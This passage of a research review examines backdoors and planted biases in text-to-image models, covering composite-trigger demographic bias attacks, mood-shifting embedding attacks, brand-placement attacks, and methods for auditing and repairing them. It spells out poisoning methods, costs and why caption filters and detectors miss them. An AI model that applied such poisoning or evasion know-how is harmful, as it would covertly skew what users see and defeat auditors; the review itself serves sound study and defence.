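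Prompts can also leave attractiveness and emotional tone unspecified. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images more attractive than photographs of real people. On three automated measures, faces generated from prompts with the word "Nigerian" had the lowest average scores. A planted bias could likewise change how flattering a group's pictures are without changing how many people from that group appear, so a count of sexes and skin colours would miss it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, planted a bias in emotional tone, which such a count would also miss.

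### Two ordinary words as a trigger

The main study of planted demographic bias is *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference. *FameBias* (2024), a later study of a related attack, credits them as the first to consider the threat in text-to-image models. Struppek and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2022, but it was Naseh and colleagues who made bias the payload and counted the results.

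Their triggers are pairs of everyday words, such as "doctor" and "reading". These pairs are called composite triggers in the title of the first version, *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (2024).

For each payload, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 poisoned images made with a public generator. Each image showed the attribute they wanted to plant, and its caption contained the two trigger words but didn't mention the attribute. An attacker could give the tampered model to a deployer, or post the images online and hope that a model's owner collects them for training.

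The final version of the paper that appeared in 2024 as *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* puts the cost of an attack at $10 to $15. The 2024 version's cost breakdown covers the poisoned images and the text that describes them, but not the computing power for training or the effort of getting anyone to use the model, so an attacker's real expenses could be higher.

The final version reports over 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models across the whole project. For each payload, GPT-4 wrote 300 varied prompts that contained both trigger words. The researchers generated 20 images per prompt with both the clean and the backdoored model, for 6,000 images each. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered yes-or-no questions about each image. The bias rates below come from the October 2024 version.

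| Trigger words | Payload | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | Female professor | 8.58% | 68.5% | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| "president" + "writing" | Bald president with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 | 5.4 |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.5 | 6.9 |
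| "president" + "writing" | Yellow wall behind the president | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 | 3.7 |
| "Chinese" + "eating" | Older Chinese person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 24.9 | 1.6 |

The increase ranges from 1.6-fold to eightfold. The abstract of the October 2024 version includes the claim that the biases "increase by 4-8x", which is wrong for the last two rows, and the final abstract omits the phrase. The ratio for the older Chinese person is low partly because the clean model already drew older people so often that the ratio could not have exceeded 2.3, even if every picture had shown one. The increase in percentage points is more useful for judging harm because it measures how much of the output the attacker changed, which was at least 63 of every 100 pictures of doctors but only about 25 of every 100 pictures of Chinese people eating.

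Two of the payloads, the dark-skinned doctor and the female professor, oppose the model's inherited bias. This is one reason the increases are so large, since a white or male payload would have started from a much higher baseline. Naseh and colleagues mention that the same method could correct a model by adding groups it underrepresents. The technical change is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as an attack depends on who makes it and whether they tell the user.

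The automatic judge was fairly reliable where the researchers checked it. On 500 pictures from the doctor payload, LLaVA found the attribute in 87.4% and human evaluators in 89.0%, and the two agreed on 97.6% of the images. For the top hat, both rates were 73.4%, but the two agreed on only 90.4% of the images. The rates matched because the disagreements in each direction cancelled out. The comparison didn't cover age, for which LLaVA was asked whether a person "looks old". In the doctor test, the question was whether the picture showed a dark-skinned person, so a dark-skinned patient would have counted too.

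### One of the two words often has an effect alone

Some bias also appears when a prompt contains only one of the composite trigger's two words, even though the trigger is meant to require both.

| Trigger words and payload | First word alone, clean → backdoored | Second word alone, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| "professor" + "cinematic": female professor | 14.7% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 37.9% |
| "doctor" + "reading": dark-skinned doctor | 16.6% → 33.9% | 9.8% → 31.1% |
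| "Chinese" + "eating": older person | 32.1% → 42.6% | 23.1% → 29.8% |
| "president" + "writing": bald, red tie | 8.5% → 18.6% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
| "Einstein" + "writing": top hat | 7.8% → 13.4% | 5.4% → 6.4% |
| "president" + "writing": yellow wall | 19.4% → 20.4% | 20.4% → 22.9% |

The bias leaks to single words because the model learns to use whatever in the caption helps predict the picture. All 400 poisoned captions for the professor payload contain the word "professor", so that word predicts a woman almost as well as the pair does. The researchers tried to confine the bias to the pair, which reduced the leak but didn't stop it. Adding poisoned images raised the bias for both the pair and the single words, though faster for the pair. The researchers don't yet know why some words leak so much more than others.

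"Professor" alone produces a woman 59.7% of the time, close to the 68.5% for "professor" and "cinematic" together, so an auditor could find this bias by testing "professor" without ever thinking of "cinematic". The president payloads are much harder to find, because an auditor who tried only "president" would see the wall colour change by one point. When a prompt contained neither word, the rates barely changed. For example, dark-skinned people appeared in 7.3% of such pictures from the clean model and 7.7% from the backdoored one.

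Leakage can also help the attacker, because few people may ever type the full pair. Naseh and colleagues argue that ordinary users can trigger the backdoor by accident, but this would probably be rare for the pairs they chose. They searched two large collections of real prompts, including a dataset with 14 million generated images, and found too few prompts containing both words, so they had GPT-4 write the test prompts. Far more people ask for a doctor than for a doctor who is reading, so the weaker bias on the single word could well affect more images than the strong bias on the pair.

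### Why a check on captions misses the attribute

People who assemble training data often discard images that don't fit their captions, commonly using CLIP to measure the fit. This check should catch crude poisoning, such as a hateful meme with a caption about a cat. It does little against planted bias, because a caption such as "A doctor reading a chart" correctly describes a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading a chart. Leaving out the doctor's skin colour doesn't create a mismatch, and honest captions usually leave it out too.

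In Naseh and colleagues' tests, about 78% of the generated image-caption pairs scored above 0.3, the similarity threshold that the makers of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, considered acceptable. Naseh and colleagues' published algorithm runs this check before it removes the attribute from the caption, so the 78% applies to captions that still named the attribute. The shortened captions might score a little lower, though they still describe everything else in the picture.

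Omitting skin colour from the captions also causes the model to learn the bias, because it treats dark skin as part of what "doctor" and "reading" look like together. If the captions said "dark-skinned doctor", the model would link the skin colour to "dark-skinned" and use it only when a prompt contained that word. Inherited bias arises in the same way, from millions of honest captions that say "nurse" under a picture of a woman. This shared mechanism makes planted and inherited bias hard to tell apart.

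An auditor could find the poisoned images by comparing many pictures with similar captions. LAION-400M contains 791 captions with both "doctor" and "reading", and Naseh and colleagues found that 20 of the corresponding images showed a dark-skinned doctor. Adding 400 poisoned images would raise the share from 2.5% to about 35%. An auditor who searched for those two words and checked the doctors' skin color would easily notice the jump, but would first have to think of that combination. The small number of unpoisoned examples also helps explain why 400 images can have such a strong effect.

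### Diluting the poison and training it away

An attacker who publishes poisoned images on the web can't control how many other images the model's owner collects. Naseh and colleagues simulated this by mixing their 400 poisoned images into training sets of 10,000 to 200,000. Even in the largest set, where only 0.2% of the images were poisoned, the bias rate stayed well above the clean model's for both payloads they tested, the doctor and the top hat.

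This is good evidence about fine-tuning on a moderately sized collection, but weaker evidence about training a generator from scratch, which the researchers avoided because of the cost. In a set the size of LAION-400M, 400 images would be one in a million, a share 2,000 times smaller than in the hardest test.

Naseh and colleagues also trained backdoored models further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean images. Again using the doctor and the top hat, they found that the bias fell as the number of images grew but remained above the clean model's rate. Wu and colleagues' hateful-meme backdoor had also survived further training, but on only ten pictures. Naseh and colleagues' result suggests that a deployer who trains a model further on tens of thousands of images can weaken a planted bias but may not remove it.

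Concept erasure is unsuitable for removing bias backdoors. It can make a model unable to draw nudity, which a deployer can do without, but a generator has to be able to draw women and dark-skinned people. The repair must therefore break the link between the trigger and the attribute while leaving the model able to draw the attribute.

Cai and colleagues attempted such a repair in *AutoDebias*. Using Naseh and colleagues' method, they planted 17 attributes in Stable Diffusion 2, including sex, race, age, hairstyles, hats and a Nike T-shirt. In the repair, a vision-language model identifies any suspicious attributes in a few sample images and proposes alternatives. Further training rewards the generator for drawing these alternatives. On average, the planted attributes appeared in 86% to 90% of images before the repair and in 12% to 20% afterwards, depending on which of three vision-language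 models was used to detect them.

Those counts are unreliable for demographic attributes. After the repair, the planted race appeared in 6.7% of images by one judge's count and 43.3% by another's. The judges disagreed even more about a rival repair method, with two counts of 95.0% and 96.7% and a third of 1.7%. An error that large could make a failed repair look like a complete success.

The repair cut the share of images showing the planted sex from 85–91% to 8–10%, but a rate that low isn't necessarily a good result. If the clean model drew men and women about equally often, the repair left the model skewed toward the other sex.

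### Would anyone notice?

Naseh and colleagues called the biases "largely undetectable" in the October 2024 version of their study. In the final abstract, they wrote more cautiously that biased images are difficult to detect without knowing the bias in advance. The stronger claim rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

One premise is that users care mainly about whether the picture matches the prompt and overlook the rest. The evidence is that CLIP scores hardly changed. For prompts with both trigger words, the average was 20.1 for the backdoored doctor model and 20.2 for the clean one. But CLIP scores measure only how well the picture matches the prompt, not what else people notice. On prompts about Einstein writing, for example, the clean model and the model backdoored to add a top hat both scored 19.9, though a user could hardly miss the hat.

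Another premise is that users won't become suspicious as long as the bias rate stays well below 100%. The rates in the main table are moderate, but they are averages over 300 prompts. When the researchers generated 1,000 images from one prompt, about 94% showed the payload on average, and for some payloads every image did. Many people generate several images from one prompt and choose the best, so the rate they see is closer to 94%. They would probably find four bald presidents in red ties suspicious, though they might not notice anything odd about four female professors in a row.

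Naseh and colleagues did not ask any users whether they noticed anything. Their human evaluators knew which attribute to look for, so their high success rate doesn't show whether users would notice the bias. Interviews could help find out. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports hour-long sessions in which 17 people viewed generated pictures and were asked to comment on the pictures' attributes, whether they matched expectations and any stereotypes. To test a planted bias fairly, the interviewer would have to let people talk about the pictures before mentioning bias.

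Research on writing tools gives the premise some indirect support. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, and most didn't notice the influence. Images may affect people differently, since a viewer takes in a whole image at once and can compare it with the next.

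The premise about auditors is stronger. Someone who knows neither the trigger nor the attribute would have to try an enormous number of word pairs, which Naseh and colleagues say isn't feasible. They therefore tested an easier case, in which the defender knows the trigger words and wants to confirm that something is wrong. They took 100 prompts with both words and 100 with only the noun, and sorted the model's internal representations of the resulting images into two groups. With the doctor backdoor, the figures for the triggered prompts were 28.1% in one group and 70.2% in the other, compared with 42.6% and 58.7% in the clean model.

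The backdoored model thus separated the two kinds of prompt more sharply, but the clean model also separated them somewhat, presumably because pictures of reading doctors differ from other pictures of doctors. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the paired percentages don't add up to 100, and for the top hat they fall far short. At best, the test shows that a defender can confirm a suspicion about a known trigger.

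Automatic bias detectors do better in published tests, but under favourable conditions. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenBias, a tool that searches a model's images for biases nobody has listed in advance, struggled with Naseh and colleagues' attack when Naseh and colleagues tested it. Cai and colleagues report 91.6% accuracy for their own detector and 31.1% for OpenBias, although the OpenBias average covers only two of the five categories. Their test used images generated from prompts containing the trigger and selected by people to show only the planted attribute. The 91.6% therefore measures how well the detector names a bias in images that clearly show it, but an auditor's main problem is obtaining such images.

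The detector also reports an attribute only if it appears more than 60 percentage points above the expected rate. If the clean model's rate is used as the expected rate, the detector would miss five of the six payloads in Naseh and colleagues' table. The dark-skinned doctor just qualifies at 62.6 points, while the female professor falls just short at 59.9. An auditor who repeated a single prompt would see higher rates and could catch more of the payloads.

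### How political are the payloads?

Naseh and colleagues present propaganda as a main danger of planted bias, but neither of the two payloads they label political favours a party, policy or candidate. One is a bald president in a red tie, and the other is a yellow wall behind a president. Red is the Republican Party's colour in the United States, but presidents from both parties have worn red ties, and the wall has no obvious political meaning.

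These payloads are stand-ins for propaganda. They show that an attacker can attach two specific details to a type of person, or change the background, in more than half of the pictures. They don't show that a picture with a real political message would go unnoticed. A red tie is unlikely to draw objections because it conveys so little, but a political message has to be clear enough for the audience to understand, and the clearer it is, the more likely the user is to see it and object.

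The Einstein payload may be more relevant to politics than either of the president payloads, because it alters the appearance of a named person. It was also the least reliable, and the hat appeared in 47.4% of pictures. Struppek and colleagues had similar difficulty adding attributes to celebrities with a very distinctive look. An attacker who wanted to change how a famous politician appears might have the same difficulty, although nobody has published a test of this with an actual candidate.

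Demographic payloads can be political even without a party symbol. Images that show a profession as belonging to one group, or an ethnic group as old, could influence arguments about hiring or immigration, depending on how viewers respond to them.

### Do skewed images change what people believe?

An experiment with ordinary images, not output from backdoored models, suggests that images can strengthen viewers' gender bias. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had looked up occupations in online images with people who had used text and with a control group. Afterwards, 423 participants took an implicit bias test of how readily they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. All three groups showed the bias. It was stronger in the image group than in the control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale ($P = 0.005$).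 The difference between the image and text groups was only 0.05 and could be due to chance ($P = 0.09$).

The researchers call the implicit-bias result suggestive. Participants in the image group also openly reported stronger gender associations, which makes it more credible that the images had an effect.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 portraits of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants saw six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and judged which was likely to be a financial manager. Those who had seen the portraits chose white men more often afterwards. The control group saw abstract fractal patterns rather than a balanced set of portraits, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the skew from the effect of seeing any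 portraits of managers.

The 85% figure reflects the model's inherited bias, not an attack. The experiment is still a fair guide to a planted bias of similar strength, because viewers respond to the pictures they see and cannot tell how the skew got into the model.

Generated faces can also affect how people judge individuals who aren't in the pictures. Alvero and colleagues had 570 US adults assess job applicants with fixed written qualifications. Some saw unedited photographs, some saw retouched versions, and others saw AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Everyone also assessed the same twelve real candidates.

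Participants who had seen the generated faces recommended 72.5% of these candidates for an interview, while those who had seen only unedited photographs recommended 77.4%. The first group also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. The experiment covered one job in one session, used unusually attractive faces, and didn't test beliefs about a social group. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not fully explain the results.

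The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants in a hiring experiment adopted the bias in a simulated AI system's recommendations. Biased images, such as pictures of doctors, probably have a weaker influence because they don't recommend a decision.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a planted bias could shift beliefs a little. They don't show how long the shift would last, and none of them measured a political opinion. Participants saw many skewed pictures in one sitting, whereas the audience for a backdoored model might see one of its pictures of a doctor in a brochure and another on a website weeks later, among hundreds of pictures from other sources. An attacker would need a widely used model and a common trigger to expose people to skewed pictures at a rate close to that in the experiments, and a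 common trigger would make the bias easier for auditors to find.

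## Bias of mood and tone

An attacker can also make a model's pictures slightly gloomier or more cheerful. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit bias, meaning one with no fixed visual feature. Depending on the prompt, a negative mood may show in a face, a posture, the light or the state of the background. In their examples, a tennis player squints and points her racket aggressively forward, a dog's ears droop, and a street kerb looks more worn.

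An auditor can count the pictures that show a particular skin colour or a red tie and compare the total with the clean model's, but can't count mood this way without knowing which detail will convey it. The detector built by Cai and colleagues looks for attributes that recur in a small sample, such as a mohawk or a tattooed arm, and ignores any that appear fewer than three times. A model backdoored to produce gloomy pictures might show a frown in one, crossed arms in another and a wet street in a third, and the detector would ignore all of these because each appears only once.

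The boundary between mood bias and demographic bias isn't sharp. In the negative version of a picture of people eating cake, one person also looked older, with greying hair. If that happened often, an auditor counting older people might find a mood bias by accident.

### How the mood gets into the picture

Huang and colleagues found that the text encoder's embeddings of gloomy descriptions differ from those of neutral ones in a fairly consistent direction. Adding this direction to a new prompt's embedding makes the picture gloomier. The same shift can produce a frown in a portrait and a bleak sky in a landscape, presumably because the denoiser has learned what gloomy versions of both look like.

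A fixed shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so the researchers added a small module that adapts it. If $v$ is the embedding of the user's prompt and $d$ is the mood direction, the altered embedding is

$$v' = v + a(v) \odot d.$$

The module computes the weights $a(v)$ from the prompt, and $\odot$ means that each weight multiplies the matching entry of $d$. The denoiser and the user's written prompt stay the same.

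The researchers also planted cultural, religious and gender biases in this way and show the resulting pictures, but they measured success only for negative and positive mood.

### Is it a backdoor?

The attack needs no trigger, since the module shifts every prompt. The definition by Wang and colleagues requires a backdoored model to match the clean model whenever the trigger is absent. A model with this module never quite does, so the module alone is a planted bias, not a backdoor. The bias lacks the rarity that hides a backdoor, but it escapes attention because the change is small.

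Huang and colleagues also describe a service that sends altered pictures only to chosen users, such as people in certain countries, and normal pictures to everyone else. The attacker chooses the condition for this hidden behaviour, but the condition is based on who the user is, and the service checks it outside the model. The formal definition still doesn't apply, because it requires the trigger to be in the prompt.

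A trigger would turn the same kind of shift into a backdoor. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a direction $s$ to a model's internal representation $h$ through a switch:

$$h' = h + T(x)\,s$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger the added term is zero, and the model computes exactly what the clean one would. Their image-generation tests concerned harmful content, not mood, but the switch would work with any direction. (In *EmoAttack* (2024) the roles are reversed, and emotional wording in the prompt is the trigger.)

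### How often the pictures looked gloomier

The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1,000 neutral captions about people. For each caption, the researchers generated two pictures from the same starting noise, one with the bias and one without. The vision-language model LLaVA then classified the biased picture as more negative than the other, more positive or similar in tone.

| Change | More negative | More positive | Similar | Structural similarity to the original |
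|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two identical pictures) | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.9% | 1.00 |
| Negative words added to the prompt | 89.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.52 |
| Negative, average direction alone | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% | 0.59 |
| Negative, full method | 80.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 0.70 |
| Positive, average direction alone | 13.9% | 85.0% | 1.1% | 0.58 |
| Positive, full method | 14.6% | 83.7% | 1.7% | 0.60 |

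The average direction alone raised the "more negative" rate from 14.4% to 82.2%. The 14.4% is LLaVA's false-alarm rate, the share of cases in which it labelled a picture more negative than an identical copy.

Identical pictures are an easy control, because LLaVA might choose one whenever two pictures differ. Two slightly different clean pictures would have been a harder test. But LLaVA's choices reversed when the researchers reversed the mood, so it was responding to more than the presence of a difference.

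For negative mood, the full method was two points less successful than the average direction, but it kept the picture closer to the original. The negative bias hardly changed the usual quality measures. The CLIP score was 36.37 with it and 36.33 without it, and FID was slightly better with it (39.1 against 39.3).

The module was trained only on descriptions of people, but it also worked on other subjects. LLaVA rated 95.1% of the altered animal pictures and 89.2% of the altered landscapes as more negative, with false-alarm rates of 9.2% and 8.1%. Both shares are higher than the 80.2% for people, and the researchers don't explain why. Some of the changes were obvious. In one example, a bus on a mountain road became a bus on the back of a tow truck.

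Results on other generators were uneven. The negative rate reached 91.2% on MUSE and about 65% on FLUX. On SDXL it was 96.4% for animals and 92.2% for landscapes but only 35.1% for people, and LLaVA rated almost as many of the pictures of people (33.4%) as more positive. It also rated 46.9% of the identical SDXL pairs as more positive. Huang and colleagues attribute this to SDXL's tendency to draw cheerful pictures, but that tendency can't explain a difference between identical pictures. The figure instead suggests that LLaVA was unreliable on these images, which makes the 35.1% hard to interpret.

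Two existing methods for removing bias barely helped, leaving the negative rate at 78.2% and 79.6%. Both target biases tied to particular words or attributes, but a mood is not tied to any single word.

### What 24 people noticed

The researchers also showed each of 24 participants 20 randomly chosen pairs of pictures. Each pair contained the original picture and the altered version, in random order. Participants first chose the picture more likely to contain an implanted bias, then the one that better reflected a specified bias, such as a negative mood. They could answer "not sure" to either question.

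| Question | Chose the altered picture | Chose the original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more likely to contain an implanted bias? | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% |
| Which is more negative? | 67.3% | 8.9% | 23.8% |

When asked which picture looked suspicious, participants chose the altered one in 50.1% of definite answers, about what guessing would produce. They were better at spotting cruder tampering. When the researchers instead added negative words to the prompt, 57.5% of answers picked the altered picture as suspicious and 22.5% picked the original.

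The study is small enough that a slight ability to detect the tampering could have gone unnoticed. Even if all 480 possible answers concerned the full method, only about 340 were definite choices, and with that many, guessing alone would usually give a result between 45% and 55%.

On the mood question, the altered picture received 88% of the definite answers, so most people could see the gloom once they knew what to look for. They didn't regard it as a sign of tampering, which is understandable, since a serious face is not an error. An auditor will therefore learn much more by asking people which picture is sadder than by asking whether anything looks wrong.

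A real user has a harder task than these participants, who saw both versions side by side and could easily spot a missing smile. A user who asks for a woman on a tennis court gets one picture, has no original to compare it with, and hasn't been told that a bias may be present. A stern expression wouldn't be unusual in such a picture, and the starting noise alone could have produced it.

A user who generates hundreds of pictures may gradually notice that nobody in them smiles, an advantage over the participants, who judged separate pairs. Huang and colleagues didn't test prolonged use or their assumption that biased pictures can influence people over time. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that biased AI systems shifted emotional judgements, often without people's awareness, but its experiment with portraits of managers concerned demographic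 bias.

### Generators have no neutral mood

A user who noticed a gloomy tendency could easily attribute it to the model's normal behaviour. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) compared the emotions in 10,000 prompts with those in the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them. About 60% of the fearful prompts led to fearful pictures, but so did nearly 40% of the other prompts. Fear was also the most over-represented emotion in pictures from SDXL and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The image classifier had no "neutral" category, so it had to assign an emotion even to dull scenes, which may have inflated some of the rates.

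Other models have the opposite bias. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested versions of the FLUX generator on prompts for happy, sad, angry and fearful faces. A version that its developers had tuned heavily for attractive pictures drew happy faces reliably, but usually drew neutral or cheerful ones when prompted for a negative emotion. It scored 0.61 for happiness and 0.27 for anger on an automatic measure of how well the face matched the requested emotion, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.62 and 0.89.

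As with demographic bias, an auditor has to compare a suspect model with a clean copy of the same version, because there is no agreed normal mood to use as a baseline.

### A hundred pictures of one city

Suppose a news site illustrates its local politics coverage with generated street scenes. Over a year it publishes a hundred pictures of a city governed by one party. Each picture is plausible, but the sky is a bit greyer than it might have been, a shop has its shutters down, and the people at the bus stop aren't talking. Pictures of cities run by the other party look normal.

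The module built by Huang and colleagues couldn't do this alone, because it shifts every prompt. The attacker would also need a switch like the one Briglia and colleagues tested, triggered by the city's name. Nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack, so the example is hypothetical.

No single picture would reveal the bias. For example, raters might score each scene from 1 (bleak) to 5 (pleasant). If scores for pictures of the city from the clean model had a standard deviation of 0.8 and the bias lowered every score by 0.3, even a person who knew each model's average score could correctly guess which model made a picture only about 57% of the time.

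A hundred pictures from each model would be enough. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{100} + \frac{0.8^2}{100}} \approx 0.11,$$

so a drop of 0.3 is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a hundred tests. If the auditor generates each pair from the same starting noise, much of the variation between pictures cancels out and fewer are needed.

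However, the pictures must be of that city. In a general test with 10,000 prompts, of which 100 mentioned it, the overall average would fall by only 0.003. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found this dilution in practice. A backdoor designed to turn pictures black and white also damaged ordinary requests for black-and-white photographs that didn't contain the trigger, and some came out in colour. By their measure, the embeddings of such prompts had shifted more than nine times as much as those of unrelated prompts. Averages over general captions had hidden the damage because few of the captions concerned that style.

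Auditors could adapt existing scales. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) collected 1.17 million judgements in which volunteers compared two street photographs from a set covering 56 cities. "Depressing" was one of the six qualities they judged, and the researchers trained neural networks to predict the answers. Those networks learned from real photographs, so an auditor would have to check that they also work on generated ones.

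*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to score generated pictures from 1 to 5 for wealth and upkeep. The scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for upkeep). Run-down buildings can make a city look gloomy, but neither score quite measures mood, since a rich street can also look bleak.

Their results also show why the auditor can't just compare the two parties' cities. Without any attack, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for wealth, against 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Cities may well have similar inherited differences, for example because one appears mostly in crime reports. The auditor has to subtract them. With $A$ for cities run by the party, $B$ for the other cities and $\bar{m}$ for the average mood score, the useful quantity is

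$$D = \left(\bar{m}_{A}^{\text{suspect}} - \bar{m}_{A}^{\text{clean}}\right) - \left(\bar{m}_{B}^{\text{suspect}} - \bar{m}_{B}^{\text{clean}}\right).$$

Comparing against the clean scores removes the inherited differences, and comparing against the other cities removes any change that affects the whole model. A clearly negative $D$ means that the suspect model's images have become gloomier for one party's cities in particular. The test needs several cities on each side, because with only one the auditor couldn't tell whether the change was related to politics.

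The audit would take modest resources. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, generated 150 street scenes for every US state and state capital with each of two models. They were testing how well the models reproduced American geography and didn't measure mood, but the same kind of collection would be enough.

To find the bias, an auditor must suspect mood, then cities, and then group the cities by governing party. Mehta and Buntain note that few studies have examined emotional bias in generators at all. The news site's editors see one acceptable picture at a time. The city's mayor has a motive to complain, but may sound thin-skinned and probably has no clean copy of the model. A researcher who studies media coverage of the two parties might find the pattern in the published pictures, but without the clean model would struggle to distinguish it from inherited bias or the editors'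 own choices.

If the company that runs the service is the attacker, outsiders can't obtain the clean model or control the starting noise. They can still compare cities, but an inherited difference would look the same as a planted one. If the company alters pictures only for chosen users, a better test is for groups in different places to enter the same prompts, pool a few hundred pictures each and compare the average mood. An inherited bias in a shared model would affect all the groups alike, so a large gap between them would mean the service treats them differently.

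## Brand placement tied to an ordinary word

Covert advertising in a generated image is a brand placement that someone arranged without the viewer being told. Suppose a user asks for a cup of coffee on a desk and gets a Starbucks cup because a marketing agency paid the deployer to put it there. This is covert advertising if the service doesn't disclose the deal, and disclosed advertising if it clearly labels the image. If the user had asked for a Starbucks cup, the logo would just be part of the request.

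The cup may also reflect inherited bias if many coffee photographs in the training data show Starbucks cups. The image can look the same in all these cases, because covert advertising depends on an agreement between people that leaves no trace in the picture.

### A burger company pays a technology firm

*BAGM*, by Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), was the first full study of advertising as a payload. In its scenario, a fast-food corporation promises a technology company more advertising revenue if the company builds the corporation's brand into its new image generator. Prompts that contain "burger" then usually produce food with that branding. The technology company makes the branding blend naturally into the picture to avoid a backlash. The peer-reviewed version, *BAGM* (2024), appeared in an information security journal.

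The researchers planted brands at three depths in the generator, and an inspector would see something different in each case.

The "surface" attack changes the tokenizer, the small program that turns the words of a prompt into ID numbers for the text encoder. When the number for "burger" appears, an added rule brings in the brand's number. The neural networks stay the same, so comparing their files with the originals would reveal no difference. But the rule is visible in the tokenizer's code, and the numbers that reach the encoder don't match the prompt. Vice and colleagues think an expert could easily detect the attack, but that other people would struggle if the rule were deep inside a software package or an online service.

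The "shallow" attack retrains the text encoder on branded photographs so that it treats "burger" much like "McDonald's burger". The denoiser is unchanged, so restoring the original encoder should remove the branding. The "deep" attack retrains the denoiser to produce McDonald's burgers when asked for burgers. Because this attack leaves the encoder unchanged, the denoiser would have to be replaced with a clean one to remove the branding.

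An altered model file is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because every customised model differs from the original and the weights don't show why someone changed them. The code for a surface attack is much stronger evidence, since there are few innocent reasons to write a rule that links "burger" to one company's name.

### How often the brand appeared

For the shallow and deep attacks, Vice and colleagues started with about 3,000 stock photographs and discarded those without a logo or with a competitor's brand. That left 1,376 photographs of McDonald's burgers (257), Coca-Cola drinks (618) and Starbucks coffees (501). The triggers were the words "burger", "drink" and "coffee". The researchers attacked three generators, Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, and produced about 21,000 images from captions of everyday photographs.

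They used CLIP to sort each image into one of three classes: the ordinary product, the brand or neither. The attack success rate is the share of images in the brand class. They also captioned each image with BLIP and counted the captions that included the brand name. The table gives the CLIP rate, with the caption rate in brackets. Vice and colleagues reported results as multiples of the clean model's rate, so dividing each result by its multiple gives the clean rate.

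| Generator | Clean model | Surface (tokenizer) | Shallow (text encoder) | Deep (denoiser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47% (12%) | 88% (39%) | 76% (25%) |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 70% (20%) | 69% (25%) | 60% (29%) |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 88% (34%) | 71% (17%) | 67% (8%) |

The abstract gives the increase as more than fivefold, but only the shallow and deep attacks on Stable Diffusion were that effective, at 6.15 and 5.30 times the clean rate. The other attacks raised the rate to between about three and just over four times the clean rate. (Vice and colleagues list the surface attack on Stable Diffusion as 2.3 times, but the clean rate implied by their other figures makes it 3.3.) The surface attack on DeepFloyd-IF only quadrupled the rate, but it added about 66 percentage points, more than the 61 points from the deep attack on Stable Diffusion.

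No attack depth worked best for all three generators. The surface attack can only produce what a model has already learned, so the researchers concluded from its success on DeepFloyd-IF that the model's original training data had included these brands. An attacker promoting an unknown brand would have to train the model to depict it.

The two measures disagree widely, and neither counts logos. CLIP had to assign each image one of three labels, so it may have classified a burger in red and yellow packaging as McDonald's even without a logo. Vice and colleagues mention images without a discernible logo. The captions probably undercount branded images, because BLIP writes short, general descriptions and can easily describe a branded cup as "a cup of coffee". For the shallow attack on Stable Diffusion, the true share of recognisably branded images is therefore probably between 39% and 88%. A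 human count of a few hundred images would have narrowed this range.

The tampering hardly affected images generated from prompts without a trigger. CLIP's average confidence that these images matched their prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.041. It didn't change at all with the surface attack, because the added rule does nothing unless the trigger appears.

### Later work on planted brands

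Later researchers have mostly treated brands as one payload among several. In generated images, Jiang and colleagues' backdoor put Tesla badges on electric cars, and Cai and colleagues' added a Nike T-shirt. Chen, Li and colleagues uploaded add-ons with a hidden logo to two public sharing sites. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger.

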